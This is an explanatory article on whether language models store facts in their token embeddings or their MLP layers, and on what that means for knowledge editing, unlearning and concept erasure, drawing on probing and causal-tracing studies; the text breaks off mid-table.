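# Facts stored in token embeddings and what they mean for editing and unlearning language models

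## What it means for a model to store a fact, change it or forget it

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on very large collections of writing. In the process it also learns facts, which it can later use to answer questions. These facts are stored somewhere in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers sometimes want to change or remove facts after training, because an answer has gone out of date or because the model can produce information about pathogens that they don't want it to provide. Training a new model from scratch is slow and expensive, so researchers have built methods that alter the weights of a finished one.

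Most of these methods modify a component called the MLP layer but not the token embeddings, the learned vectors that represent each word as it enters the model. In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) suspect that this omission is part of why supposedly erased knowledge keeps coming back. Whether they are right depends on how much knowledge the embeddings store and on what counts as storing it.

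### From a prompt to an answer

A model given the prompt "The capital of France is" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer turns this prompt into five tokens, one for each word, but splits rarer names into pieces. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, give the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea".

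The model then looks up each token's row in a large table, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a list of a few thousand numbers. The row for "France" is the same in a cookbook as in a history of the Hundred Years' War, because the model has not yet used the surrounding text.

The model now has five vectors, one at each position, and every later layer adds something to them. Geva and colleagues write the update (leaving out some normalization steps) as

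$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $x_i^0$ is the embedding of token $i$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is what the MLP layer adds. The running sum at each position is the residual stream. Since layers only add, the original embedding remains a term in the sum right to the end, though later terms can swamp it or cancel it.

Attention consists of many heads. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, and copies over a transformed mixture of their vectors. No other component moves information between positions. In the example, the model has to produce its answer at the position of "is", a token with no connection to France, so some head must bring over the information needed for the answer.

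An MLP layer works on one position at a time. In its simplest form it computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ compares the incoming vector with thousands of learned patterns, the function $\sigma$ damps the weak matches, and $W_{\text{out}}$ adds a particular vector for each strong one. Researchers therefore often describe MLP layers as a store of keys (the patterns) and values (the vectors added). For example, a strong match with a pattern for "France" could add a vector that raises the score of "Paris". Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found that models do sometimes use a mechanism about this simple. They gave models of 124 million to 176 billion parameters tasks such as completing "Poland is to Warsaw as China is to", and a key part of the mechanism was often a simple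 addition, typically by an MLP layer.

After the last layer, the model compares the vector at "is" with each row of the unembedding matrix, which again has one row per token. Each comparison gives a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities. If the earlier steps have worked, "Paris" gets the highest probability.

### One table or two, and how large

Some models have tied embeddings, meaning they use a single table both to read tokens in and to score tokens at the end, while others learn two separate tables. According to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma models have tied embeddings, Llama 3 and OLMo 2 do not, and Qwen3 models have them only up to 4 billion parameters. Tying saves the largest share of parameters in small models. In Pythia, a family of research models with two tables, the tables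 make up more than 73% of all parameters in the 70-million-parameter version and about 9% in the 2.8-billion-parameter version.

Suslik and colleagues ran their experiments on two small open-weight models from 2024, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, which differ in the share of their weights used for embeddings. Google's technical report *Gemma 2* (2024) lists a vocabulary of 256,128 tokens for the 2B model, with a vector of 2,304 numbers for each token. Its embeddings therefore have 590 million weights, 22.6% of the model's 2.61 billion. For Llama-3.1-8B, *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) lists 128,256 tokens and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so the input table has 525 million weights, about 6.5% of the model's 8 billion. The output table is the same size, which brings the total to 13%. Llama's 32 MLP layers have about 5.6 billion weights, 70% of the model.

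The embedding table's share of a model's weights doesn't measure its share of the model's knowledge. Most rows stand for ordinary words, word endings, fragments of code or text in other scripts. Whatever Gemma's table holds about France has to fit into the 2,304 numbers of one row, or a handful of rows if we include "French" and "Paris".

Tying also affects what the table is likely to contain. Lopardo and colleagues compared two training runs of OLMo-1B, one tied and one untied, on different versions of the same dataset. They fitted a linear map between the tables, then measured how closely each token's vectors matched. The tied table was closer to the untied output table (mean cosine similarity 0.72) than to the untied input table (0.53). Their explanation is that learning signals from the output end dominate early in training. In the untied run, the input vectors had changed less than the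 output vectors after 20,000 steps (similarity to their starting values of 0.87 and 0.56, respectively).

Gemma's row for "France" may contain a trace of "Paris" because the trace helped Gemma predict when "France" comes next, so Llama's input table may not contain the same trace. Changing Gemma's row for "Paris" affects both how the model processes the word as input and how likely it is to produce it. The same edit to Llama's input table doesn't change the separate row Llama uses to score "Paris" as a possible next word.

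### Editing, unlearning and erasure

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, represent a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). The model counts as knowing the fact if it predicts the object when given a prompt that expresses the subject and the relation. This definition leaves out much of what people call knowledge, such as how to carry out a laboratory procedure, but it makes single facts easy to test.

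Knowledge editing replaces $(s, r, o)$ with $(s, r, o^*)$, for example (France, capital, Paris) with (France, capital, Lyon). Meng and colleagues score an edit by efficacy (the model gives the new answer to the original prompt), paraphrase (it also gives the new answer when the prompt is reworded) and specificity (its answers about unrelated facts don't change). *The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) calls these reliability, generalization and locality. None of these scores requires the old fact to be gone, so a model that answers "Lyon" to every phrasing passes even if it still stores the association with Paris.

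Unlearning has a more demanding aim. Under the definition that Baser and colleagues use, the model should no longer recall the fact's object and should behave as though it had never trained on the fact. They require the unlearning to hold when the prompt is paraphrased (efficacy) and to leave the model's other predictions unchanged (utility). They also require privacy, meaning that someone who queries the model cannot tell a removed fact from one it never learned.

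Concept erasure means unlearning everything about one subject, such as Harry Potter, the example Suslik and colleagues use. They require the change to be persistent, meaning that it alters the weights rather than adding a filter when the model is used, and robust, meaning that it withstands attempts to recover the knowledge. If a concept is fully erased, the model should score 25% on four-option multiple-choice questions about it, the same as guessing. They measure damage to the model's other knowledge and abilities with questions on neighbouring topics (other fantasy novels, in the Potter case), the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and ratings of whether the model still writes coherently and follows instructions. They test robustness with a relearning test, in which they briefly train the erased model on a few paragraphs about the concept and ask the questions again.

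The form of the question also matters, because a model that cannot produce an answer in free text may still pick it from a list. Suslik and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests were harder for erasure methods to pass than open questions, so an evaluation that uses only open questions can make an erasure look more thorough than it is.

### Four meanings of "stored here"

When somebody says that a model stores the capital of France in certain weights, they could mean any of four things:

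1. An observer can read the fact from those weights.
2. The model uses those weights when it recalls the fact.
3. Changing those weights stops the model from giving the fact.
4. Once those weights have changed, nobody can recover the fact from the model.

People often offer evidence for one of these as if it supported another.

Readability is the least demanding standard for storing a fact. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) says roughly that a model has stored a fact if some mapping can learn to get from the subject and relation to the object with the model's help, where learning this without the model may be difficult. The definition has two weaknesses. A powerful enough mapping can learn much of the link between subject and object itself, and a model may contain readable information that it never uses.

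Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state to recall a fact by interfering with the model while it runs. In causal tracing, for instance, they corrupt the input and look for the internal states that bring back the original answer when restored. Papers can move quickly from this evidence of use to a claim about where the fact is stored. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) found that disabling the MLP layers removed much more of the measured causal effect than disabling attention did. The paper concludes that models store factual knowledge about entities primarily in MLP layers, and it applies its unlearning method to those layers.

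Editing weights can change a fact even if the model doesn't normally use those weights to recall it. The Bau Lab's *Factual Association*, a page of course notes from an interpretability research group, describes experiments in which editing weights in one place changed a fact that causal tracing had located in another. A successful edit therefore shows that the edited weights can override the model's answer, but not that the original answer came from them.

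A model can stop giving a fact in its answers without losing the fact itself. The experiments in *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) trained a model on one fact after another and tracked the log-probability it assigned to a sentence stating each one. The model later failed every held-out question about some of the earlier facts. Yet where training had used repeated statements, these forgotten facts kept about 69% of the gain in log-probability from their original training. When asked about them, the model mostly gave the newest fact instead. Training on varied examples produced only three forgotten facts, too few to say much about. The forgetting here was a side effect of further training, but deliberate erasure could leave a model in the same condition and still score well when tested with questions.

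### Carrying a fact or being the key to it

Embeddings are an awkward case because everything a model does with the word "France" passes through the embedding row for "France". Replacing that row with random numbers would very likely make the model fail to name the country's capital, whether the row contained the fact itself or only a distinctive pattern that later layers use to find the fact.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, put both possibilities in mathematical form. Let $\Phi(u)$ be the vector for an item $u$, and $f(u)[v]$ the score that the model gives to $v$ after reading $u$. In what they call associative memory,

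$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u)^{T}\, W\, \Phi(v), \qquad W \approx \sum_{(u,v)} \Phi(u) \otimes \Phi(v)$$

The matrix $W$ has one term for every pair the model has memorized. The vectors can be arbitrary, as long as they are nearly at right angles to one another. Multiplying $W$ by the vector for "France" cancels almost every term except the one that contains "France", leaving the vector for "Paris". The embedding row for "France" serves only as a key. It contains no information about Paris, and scrambling it doesn't change the entry in $W$.

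In geometric memory there is no separate matrix:

$$f(u)[v] = \Phi(u) \cdot \Phi(v)$$

The score is high because training placed the two vectors near each other. In this case the vectors store the association, and scrambling one of them destroys it.

Networks of the same design can store facts either in the geometry of their embeddings or as a lookup table. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained models to memorize the links of artificial graphs, including a star with many long arms. The embeddings of nodes on the same arm moved closer together, even for nodes that had never appeared side by side in training and even when the model saw only single links. When the researchers froze the embeddings in small networks, so that only one intermediate layer could learn, those networks still fitted the data but stored it as a lookup table. The researchers suggest that geometric storage may limit editing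 and unlearning, since moving one vector disturbs its relations to all the others.

Extrapolating from these graphs to a large language model is a big step. Each graph has only one relation, "is linked to", while France has a capital, a currency, a president and a national anthem, and one embedding row would have to encode each of them separately. A row also belongs to a token rather than a thing in the world, so "Jordan" has the same row whether it means a country, a river or a basketball player. Large models probably store some coarse or frequent associations in the row itself and the rest in later layers, which the row helps to retrieve. Noroozizadeh and colleagues also allow that the geometry may form in layers other than the token embeddings.

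Whether a token's embedding row holds a fact or is only a key to it matters in practice for erasure. Suppose a developer scrambles the row for "France". If the row was only a key, the entry for Paris is still in the later layers, and a prompt that reaches it by another route, such as "Frankreich" or "the country across the Channel from England", may retrieve it. A little training on French cookery might also make it retrievable again by moving the row back to roughly where it was, even though the cookery text never mentions the capital. If the row held the fact itself, neither method should work so easily. This contrast is imperfect, because in a geometric memory the facts about cheese and wine help determine where the vector for "France" belongs, and "Paris" may be close to that position, so training on cookery might still restore the fact.

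## Facts that can be read directly from token embeddings

One way to test whether an embedding row holds a fact is to try to read the fact from that row alone, without the rest of the model. Researchers did this with word vectors years before today's language models existed, and much of what they learned also applies to token embeddings.

### Word vectors before language models

In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google published word2vec, which gives each word a vector by training a small network on a simple task. In one version, the network sees a word and has to predict the words around it. The resulting vectors turned out to support a kind of arithmetic. If you take the vector for "Paris", subtract "France" and add "Italy", the nearest remaining word is "Rome". (The usual procedure leaves the three input words out of the search.)

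Word2vec gives similar vectors to words with similar neighbours. This is why "Paris" minus "France" plus "Italy" gives a vector close to "Rome", even though nothing in training labels the capital cities. "Paris" often appears near "French" and "Seine", but also near words that surround any capital, such as "embassy" and "parliament". Subtracting "France" removes much of the French part, and adding "Italy" puts an Italian part in its place. Each vector has only a few hundred numbers, too few to hold a separate count for every neighbour, so training compresses the counts into directions that many words share.

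Word usage also reflects geography. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, used newspaper text to rate how similarly the names of the 50 largest cities in the United States were used, pair by pair. They then placed the cities on a plane using only these ratings, and the positions correlated with the real longitudes and latitudes. However, *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) points out that the text did not distinguish the map from its mirror image. Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, used word vectors to predict more specific facts, taken from database entries for countries and cities.

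Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, looked for the words that carry the geographic signal. Places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while places further west were closer to words tied to American universities, such as "ucla" and "purdue". No single word correlated with a coordinate at more than about 0.45, but a regression can combine many weak correlations. Some of the signal may come from cities that writers mention together. *Reconstructing Maps from Text* describes an experiment that controlled which words occurred together and found that older word-vector models needed direct co-occurrence to reproduce a map.

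A language model learns its embeddings by predicting the next token, a task related to word2vec's, so we should expect them to contain similar information. There is less pressure to store it there, though, because a language model also has dozens of layers above the embedding matrix, while word2vec has almost nowhere else to store what it learns.

### Categories and translations

Grindrod and Grindrod (2025), in *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, sorted the 50,265 token embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019, into 200 clusters using only their positions in the embedding space. They set aside 74 clusters of word pieces, symbols and other uninformative tokens. They listed 67 of the remaining clusters as clearly grouped by meaning, including clusters of countries, companies, body parts, American sports teams and political names (Trump, Obama, Putin).

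The paper also tests the clusters statistically, since people can find a theme in almost any list. It uses published ratings of words for five properties, such as pleasantness and concreteness, and compares each cluster's ratings with those of 100,000 random sets of the same size. In 73 clusters, the ratings for at least one property had a distribution that would almost never arise by chance. Some of these results may reflect a correlated property, as the paper acknowledges, but grammar and spelling alone are unlikely to explain them all.

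*Hyperpolyglot LLMs* (Wen-Yi and Mimno, 2023) compares the input embeddings of two multilingual model families and finds quite different layouts. In XLM-RoBERTa, tokens mostly had neighbours in their own writing system, and a token's 50 nearest neighbours came from 1.64 writing systems or symbol classes on average. In mT5 the average was 7.61, and many of the neighbours were translations. The neighbours of "Nike" in mT5 included the brand's name in Japanese, Arabic and Korean, along with Reebok, Puma and "sneaker". In XLM-RoBERTa they included Adidas, but also Sony, BMW and Toyota. Wen-Yi and Mimno don't explain what causes these patterns.

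The mT5 result suggests that similar information about one thing can be stored in many embedding rows. Even within English, a tokenizer may have separate tokens for "France" with and without a preceding space, so erasing information from one row can leave close copies in others.

Suslik and colleagues cite both studies to support their claim that token embeddings contain a nontrivial portion of a model's knowledge. The studies do show that the rows contain more than arbitrary labels, but a category or a neighbourhood is much less than a fact of the form (France, capital, Paris). If "Paris" lies near "France", we cannot tell from the distance alone whether Paris is the capital, the largest city or just a frequent topic in articles about France. The cluster that Grindrod and Grindrod labelled "Cities" has California among its five most central members. California is associated with cities,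 and a vector that encodes this association could help a model predict text about them, but anyone who read the cluster as a list of facts would wrongly conclude that California is a city.

### How a linear probe works

To test for a definite relation, researchers usually fit a linear probe, a simple formula that turns a vector into an answer. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used probes to predict the coordinates of places and the dates of people and events from the internal vectors of Llama-2 models. For latitude, the procedure is:

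1. Collect place names with known latitudes, and set some of them aside for testing.
2. Take one vector for each remaining place and stack the vectors into a matrix $A$, with the latitudes in a column $Y$.
3. Find the weights $W$ that best predict $Y$ from $A$:

$$\hat{W} = \arg\min_W \; \|Y - AW\|^2 + \lambda\|W\|^2$$

4. Multiply the vectors of the test places by $\hat{W}$ and compare the predictions with the true latitudes.

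The first term measures the error, and the second penalizes large weights, with $\lambda$ setting the size of the penalty. If the vectors come directly from the embedding matrix, a good score on the test places means that its rows contain information related to latitude.

The test places matter because even a linear probe can overfit. A vector in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 numbers, so with fewer than 4,096 training places and a small enough penalty, the probe can generally fit any latitudes, including random ones. A second control is to shuffle the latitudes among the places and repeat the whole procedure. The score on the test places should then drop to about zero. If it doesn't, information is probably leaking from the training set into the test set.

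When the answers are words, the probe also needs a frequency baseline, which predicts the most common answers regardless of the subject. If most people in a dataset are men, a probe for gender can score well by always predicting "male". Finally, randomly chosen test places usually have neighbours in the training set, so the probe can succeed by recognizing that a place is, say, Spanish. Holding out a whole continent is a much harder test because it prevents this.

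### What probes find in the input embeddings

Gurnee and Tegmark started at the first layer, so their results don't show how much was already in the embeddings. Barenholtz measured this using two of their datasets, which cover 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures. The table gives $R^2$ on the test items, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Vector given to the probe | Latitude | Longitude | Year of death |
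|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe word vectors, averaged over the name | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Word2vec vectors, averaged over the name | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama-2-7B, embedding of the name's last token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Llama-2-7B, average embedding of all the name's tokens | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, layer 24 of 32 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The embeddings capture geographic information about as well as word vectors from a decade earlier, and later layers do much better. Pythia-2.8B shows the same pattern. Pythia's input and output embeddings are not tied, so weight tying cannot explain why its input embeddings contain geographic information.

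The geographic information behind an $R^2$ of about 0.5 is probably mostly coarse. Guessing the average position of places in each place's country would score 0.96 or 0.97. Within countries, predictions from Llama's last-token embeddings correlated with the true latitudes at only 0.10. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, probes on the older word vectors and on layer 19 of Llama-2 did worse than guessing the average. The probes seem to have sorted names into familiar regions, which is useful but less precise than finding each place's coordinates.

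Caution is also needed because 97% of these names take more than one token in Pythia's tokenizer, so the "last token" is usually a fragment. Grindrod and Grindrod found a cluster of such fragments in RoBERTa, including "ville", "ley" and "ford". An ending like "ford" is a decent clue that a place is in England or somewhere English settlers named. A probe can use that clue even for a town that was absent from the model's training data, in which case its result reflects a fact about place names rather than about the town.

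Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of facts in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They fitted probes for 42 relations, such as a person's occupation, a company's founder and a building's architect, in five language models. Each probe predicted the unembedding row of the answer's first token, and they ranked every token in the vocabulary by how well it matched the prediction. They scored the rankings by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 when the right token comes first, 1/2 when it is second, and so on. No subject appeared in both the training and the test set.

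In Llama-3.1-8B, the score for facts about people was 0.44 at the embeddings and 0.70 at the best layer. The corresponding scores were 0.31 and 0.55 for buildings, and 0.26 and 0.46 for films. Llama-3.1-8B also has separate input and output embeddings, so here too the signal is in the rows of the input embedding matrix.

It is hard to judge how much of the 0.44 reflects knowledge of particular people. The relations for people include gender, religion and main language, which have a few very common answers, and a first name or surname offers clues to all three. Ravfogel and colleagues compared their probes with a baseline that always gives the most common answer, but only at the best layers. In a second test, on facts drawn from Wikipedia, probes at the best layers put the right token first 53–55% of the time, against 14–18% for that baseline. There is no such comparison at the embeddings,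 so the lower scores there could be due in large part to common answers and suggestive names.

### Deriving the readout from the model itself

A probe learns its formula from examples, so some of its success may come from the fitting. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, avoided this by extracting the formula from the model. Let $s$ be the vector for a subject such as "France" at some layer, and $F(s)$ the model's final vector when the prompt asks for the capital. Near any particular subject $s_0$, calculus gives the approximation

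$$F(s) \approx F(s_0) + W(s - s_0), \qquad W = \frac{\partial F}{\partial s}$$

The researchers averaged $W$ and the constant term over eight example subjects. They scaled up $W$ because it tended to underestimate changes, then applied the result to new subjects. They measured faithfulness, which is how often this linear approximation gave the same first token as the full model.

"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For almost half of them, a linear map from the subject's vector gave the same answer as the model more than 60% of the time. This rate of agreement, called faithfulness, reached 88% for a country's capital but only 6% for a company's chief executive, even though GPT-J correctly named the executives of dozens of companies. A model can therefore store a fact that a linear map cannot recover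 from the subject's vector.

The shortcut did much worse when applied to the subject's embedding, before any layer had processed it. Hernandez and colleagues also chose a layer for each relation, based on how well editing the vector there changed the model's answer. They chose the embedding layer for only two relations, the typical gender of a first name (80% faithful) and the year a US president won election (52%). The first has only two possible answers, and the data for the second cover only 19 presidents. One would also expect an embedding row to hold a first name's typical gender, because it is a fact about the word rather than about any one person. They chose the first layer for a country's language and the third for its capital and currency. Both layers are early, but they come after the embedding matrix.

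Even a high score at the embedding layer would have been ambiguous, because $W$ comes from the model's later layers and may contain some of the facts they store. In an associative memory, for example, a linear map from the embedding to the answer works well even though the embedding is only a key. This is less of a problem for an ordinary probe tested on new subjects, because it has never had access to their answers.

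The contrast between relations persists in newer models. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) reports faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for a person's father in OLMo-3-7B. The researchers could predict much of the variation across 28 relations without using the relations themselves. They gave the model neutral prompts such as "Russia is known for" and measured how prominent each answer was among the outputs that the subject's vector promoted. This measure had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness, which answer frequency did not explain.

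The facts that are easiest to read linearly thus tend to be ones the model already associates strongly with the subject. A strong enough association may be most of what a linear readout requires, which makes association and fact somewhat harder to tell apart. A survey of readable facts will also probably miss obscure ones. Scoring by first token, on the other hand, can overstate how many facts are readable. For 54 of 91 people whose university the researchers asked about, the model's answer began with "University", which a readout can match without identifying the institution.

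We can't tell from these scores whether the model uses the information. To test this, Hernandez and colleagues changed the subject's vector in the direction that should produce a different answer and let the model continue. For capitals, the model gave the new answer 99% of the time, which is good evidence that it uses the vector at that layer. The same experiment is harder to interpret at the embedding layer. Pushing the vector for one president towards the vector for another may change whom the prompt is about. The model would then give a different election year even if the embedding were only a key for looking up the year elsewhere in the model.

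### Names without a row of their own

The token "France" is a good candidate for storing facts because it is frequent, nearly always refers to the same country, and has its own row in the embedding matrix. Training can adjust that row whenever the model has to predict "Paris" or "euro" in a text about France. A researcher could train a probe to predict capitals from the rows of other countries, then test it on the row for "France". If "Paris" ranked first among all tokens, and the controls supported the result, it would be reasonable to say that France's capital can be read from the row.

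The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into four tokens, "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea", so the embedding matrix has no single row for him. Other words and names that contain the token "Men" share its row, and many more share the row for "ro". Training on an article about Mennea's 200-metre world record adjusts all four rows a little, but training on other text moves them in other directions. "Piet" followed by "ro" may suggest an Italian man, but the model can link the name to the record only after attention has combined the four tokens in the early layers.

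Barenholtz tested vectors from Wikipedia2Vec, a program that gives a vector to every word and every Wikipedia article. Predicting a person's year of death from the average of the word vectors in their name gave an $R^2$ of 0.65. Using the vector for the person's own article gave 0.80, about the same as the best layer of Llama-2-7B. A fixed vector can evidently hold a good deal of information about a person if it belongs to that person alone.

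Ravfogel and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small one-layer model that they trained until it had memorized about 4,600 entities and their attributes. With one token per word, most names spanned several tokens, and probes on the embeddings ranked the right answer first 71% of the time. In a similar experiment with one token per entity, probes did so over 97% of the time. A one-layer model has few other places to store facts, so these percentages don't carry over to large models, though the direction of the effect probably does.

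Tokenizers tend to give whole tokens to frequent strings, so the entities with their own rows in the embedding matrix are mostly famous. Some of these share a row, as different entities named Jordan do. Names of pathogens and chemical compounds are rarer and more likely to be split into several tokens. The probes described here also did not test for knowledge of procedures, which is often developers' main worry.

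## Following a fact through the network during recall

Researchers test whether a model uses the information that probes find in its embeddings by changing its internal vectors while it processes a prompt and measuring how the answer changes. Such experiments helped make MLP layers the usual target for editing and unlearning.

### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find the internal vectors that matter most when a model recalls a fact. One of their prompts was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The procedure needs three kinds of run:

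1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save the vector $h_i^{(l)}$ at every position $i$ and layer $l$.
2. The model processes the prompt again, but the researchers first add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens. The standard deviation of the noise is three times that of the embeddings. The model can no longer tell what the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
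3. The researchers repeat the noisy run, but at one position and one layer they put back the vector saved in step 1. The rest of the network then runs as usual. They do this for each position and layer in turn.

Let $P[o]$ be the probability of the right answer in the clean run, $P_*[o]$ its probability in the noisy run, and $P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o]$ its probability in the noisy run with one clean vector restored. Two differences summarize the experiment:

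$$\text{total effect} = P[o] - P_*[o], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{*,\,h_i^{(l)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector, at the subject's last token in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points, almost half of the loss. Restoring vectors in the last layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, which is unsurprising because the model produces its answer from that position.

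The vector restored at layer 15 includes the embedding and everything that earlier layers have added, so the peak there doesn't show that layer 15 supplied the information. To separate these contributions, Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. At the subject's last token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs.

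Meng and colleagues also restored clean vectors while holding the MLP outputs at that token to their noisy values. Restoring a vector from the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring one from higher layers worked almost as well as before. Holding the attention outputs to their noisy values instead produced no such change. They concluded that middle MLP layers recall the subject's properties and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They tested this idea by rewriting the weights of one such MLP layer with an editing method called ROME.

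### Why the noise cannot locate the fact

Causal tracing provides little evidence about what the embeddings contain, because it adds noise to them. If the subject is a single token, such as "France", restoring its embedding undoes the only change the researchers made, so the model behaves exactly as in the clean run and the indirect effect equals the total effect. This is true whether the embedding contains the name of the capital or only an arbitrary pattern. If the name has several tokens, restoring one embedding leaves the others noisy, and the indirect effect depends on how much the model needs the rest of the name.

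Restoring the MLP outputs doesn't show whether the embedding holds part of the fact either. Imagine two models that both know the capital of France. In the first, the embedding row for "France" is only a key, and an MLP layer responds to it by adding a vector for "Paris". In the second, the row contains a weak signal for "Paris", which an MLP layer amplifies. The noise would mask both the key and the signal, and restoring the MLP output would bring back "Paris" in both models. Their causal traces could look the same, even though an edit to the MLP layer would leave part of the fact in the second model's embeddings.

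The experiment with frozen MLP outputs makes it unlikely that the embedding row for "France" contains "Paris" in a form that attention heads could copy directly to the end of the prompt. If it did, restoring the embedding should help even when the MLP outputs stay noisy, but in GPT-2 XL it generally didn't. That result is an average, so a minority of very common facts might behave differently.

### MLP layers as keys and values

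The description of MLP layers as a store of keys and values comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. ("Feed-forward layer" is another name for an MLP layer.) They write the layer's computation as

$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{T}) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

The function $f$ typically turns negative numbers into zero, so a value $v_i$ contributes nothing when its key $k_i$ doesn't match the input. Researchers call each key-value pair a neuron.

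To see what the keys respond to, the researchers took a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles and sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys. For each key, they collected the 25 pieces of training text that matched it most strongly. Graduate students looked for patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the matching texts often ended in the same word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic or meaning, such as television shows or a range of times.

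The values were harder to interpret. The researchers compared each value with the output table to see which token it promoted most, then checked whether that token came next in the text that best matched the key. In the first ten layers it almost never did. In the upper layers the rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A single input activated hundreds of neurons in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction matched none of its neurons' top predictions.

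These results concern patterns in text, such as a phrase that usually comes before a particular word. They don't show that a neuron stores a fact like the capital of France. Meng and colleagues adapted the idea to facts by treating the layer's whole output matrix as an associative memory. In their version, the key for a subject is the pattern of activity across all the layer's neurons. The matrix turns that pattern into a vector containing the subject's properties, so a fact doesn't need its own neuron.

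MLP layers can store facts in this way. In *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated the weights of a fact-storing MLP directly, without training. Their MLP works inside a transformer block and needs a number of parameters proportional to $F \log F$ to store $F$ facts, which is the best possible rate. Earlier experiments found that trained language models store facts at close to this rate. The construction shows one way they could do this, but a trained model might still divide its facts among MLP layers, attention and embeddings.

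### Recall in three steps

Geva and colleagues (2023) traced how information moves between positions during recall. They used about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL answered correctly and a similar number for GPT-J, such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the answer is "Apple". Only attention can move information between positions, so they blocked the last position from attending to chosen tokens over several consecutive layers and measured the effect on the answer.

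Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and the layers where this mattered most came earlier. From these and further experiments, the researchers described recall as three steps:

1. Early layers add information about the subject to the vector at its last token.
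2. Attention carries information about the relation ("is owned by") to the last position.
3. Attention heads at the last position use the relation to extract the right attribute from the subject's vector.

For the first step, they compared the subject's vector with the output table and listed the 50 tokens with the highest scores. For "Iron Man" at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, these included "Marvel", "Ultron", "armor" and "Stark". They then calculated the "attributes rate", the share of the 50 tokens that appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, excluding common words. At the subject's last token, this rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers to zero at that token reduced the rate by about 88%, while doing the same to attention reduced it by less than 30%.

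Attention has a larger role in the third step than in the account by Meng and colleagues. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, the vector that attention added at the last position had the final answer as its top token in at least one layer. MLP layers did this for 31.3%. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads were not just copying whatever was most prominent there. In the Beats Music example, they somehow selected "Apple" from everything the subject's vector contained.

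Some of the facts seem to be in the heads' own weights. Let $E$ be the embedding matrix, with one column per token in this notation, and $W_{VO}$ the matrix that a head applies to the vectors it copies. Geva and colleagues calculated

$$G = E^{T} W_{VO}\, E$$

which gives a score for every pair of tokens. In 30.2% of the cases where attention extracted the answer in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, there was a head for which the answer was among the ten highest-scoring partners of one of the subject's tokens. In GPT-2 XL these mappings involved 150 heads, some of which had hundreds of them.

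This formula has the same form as an associative memory, with the head's matrix as the store and the subject's embedding as the key. It is only an approximation, because earlier layers have changed the vector considerably by the time it reaches a head in an upper layer. But if the mappings contribute to recall, unlearning that changes only MLP layers leaves them in place, and a relearning test might then restore the answer by strengthening them.

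### What the embeddings contribute

Geva and colleagues also calculated the attributes rate for the embeddings, before any layer had processed them.

| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
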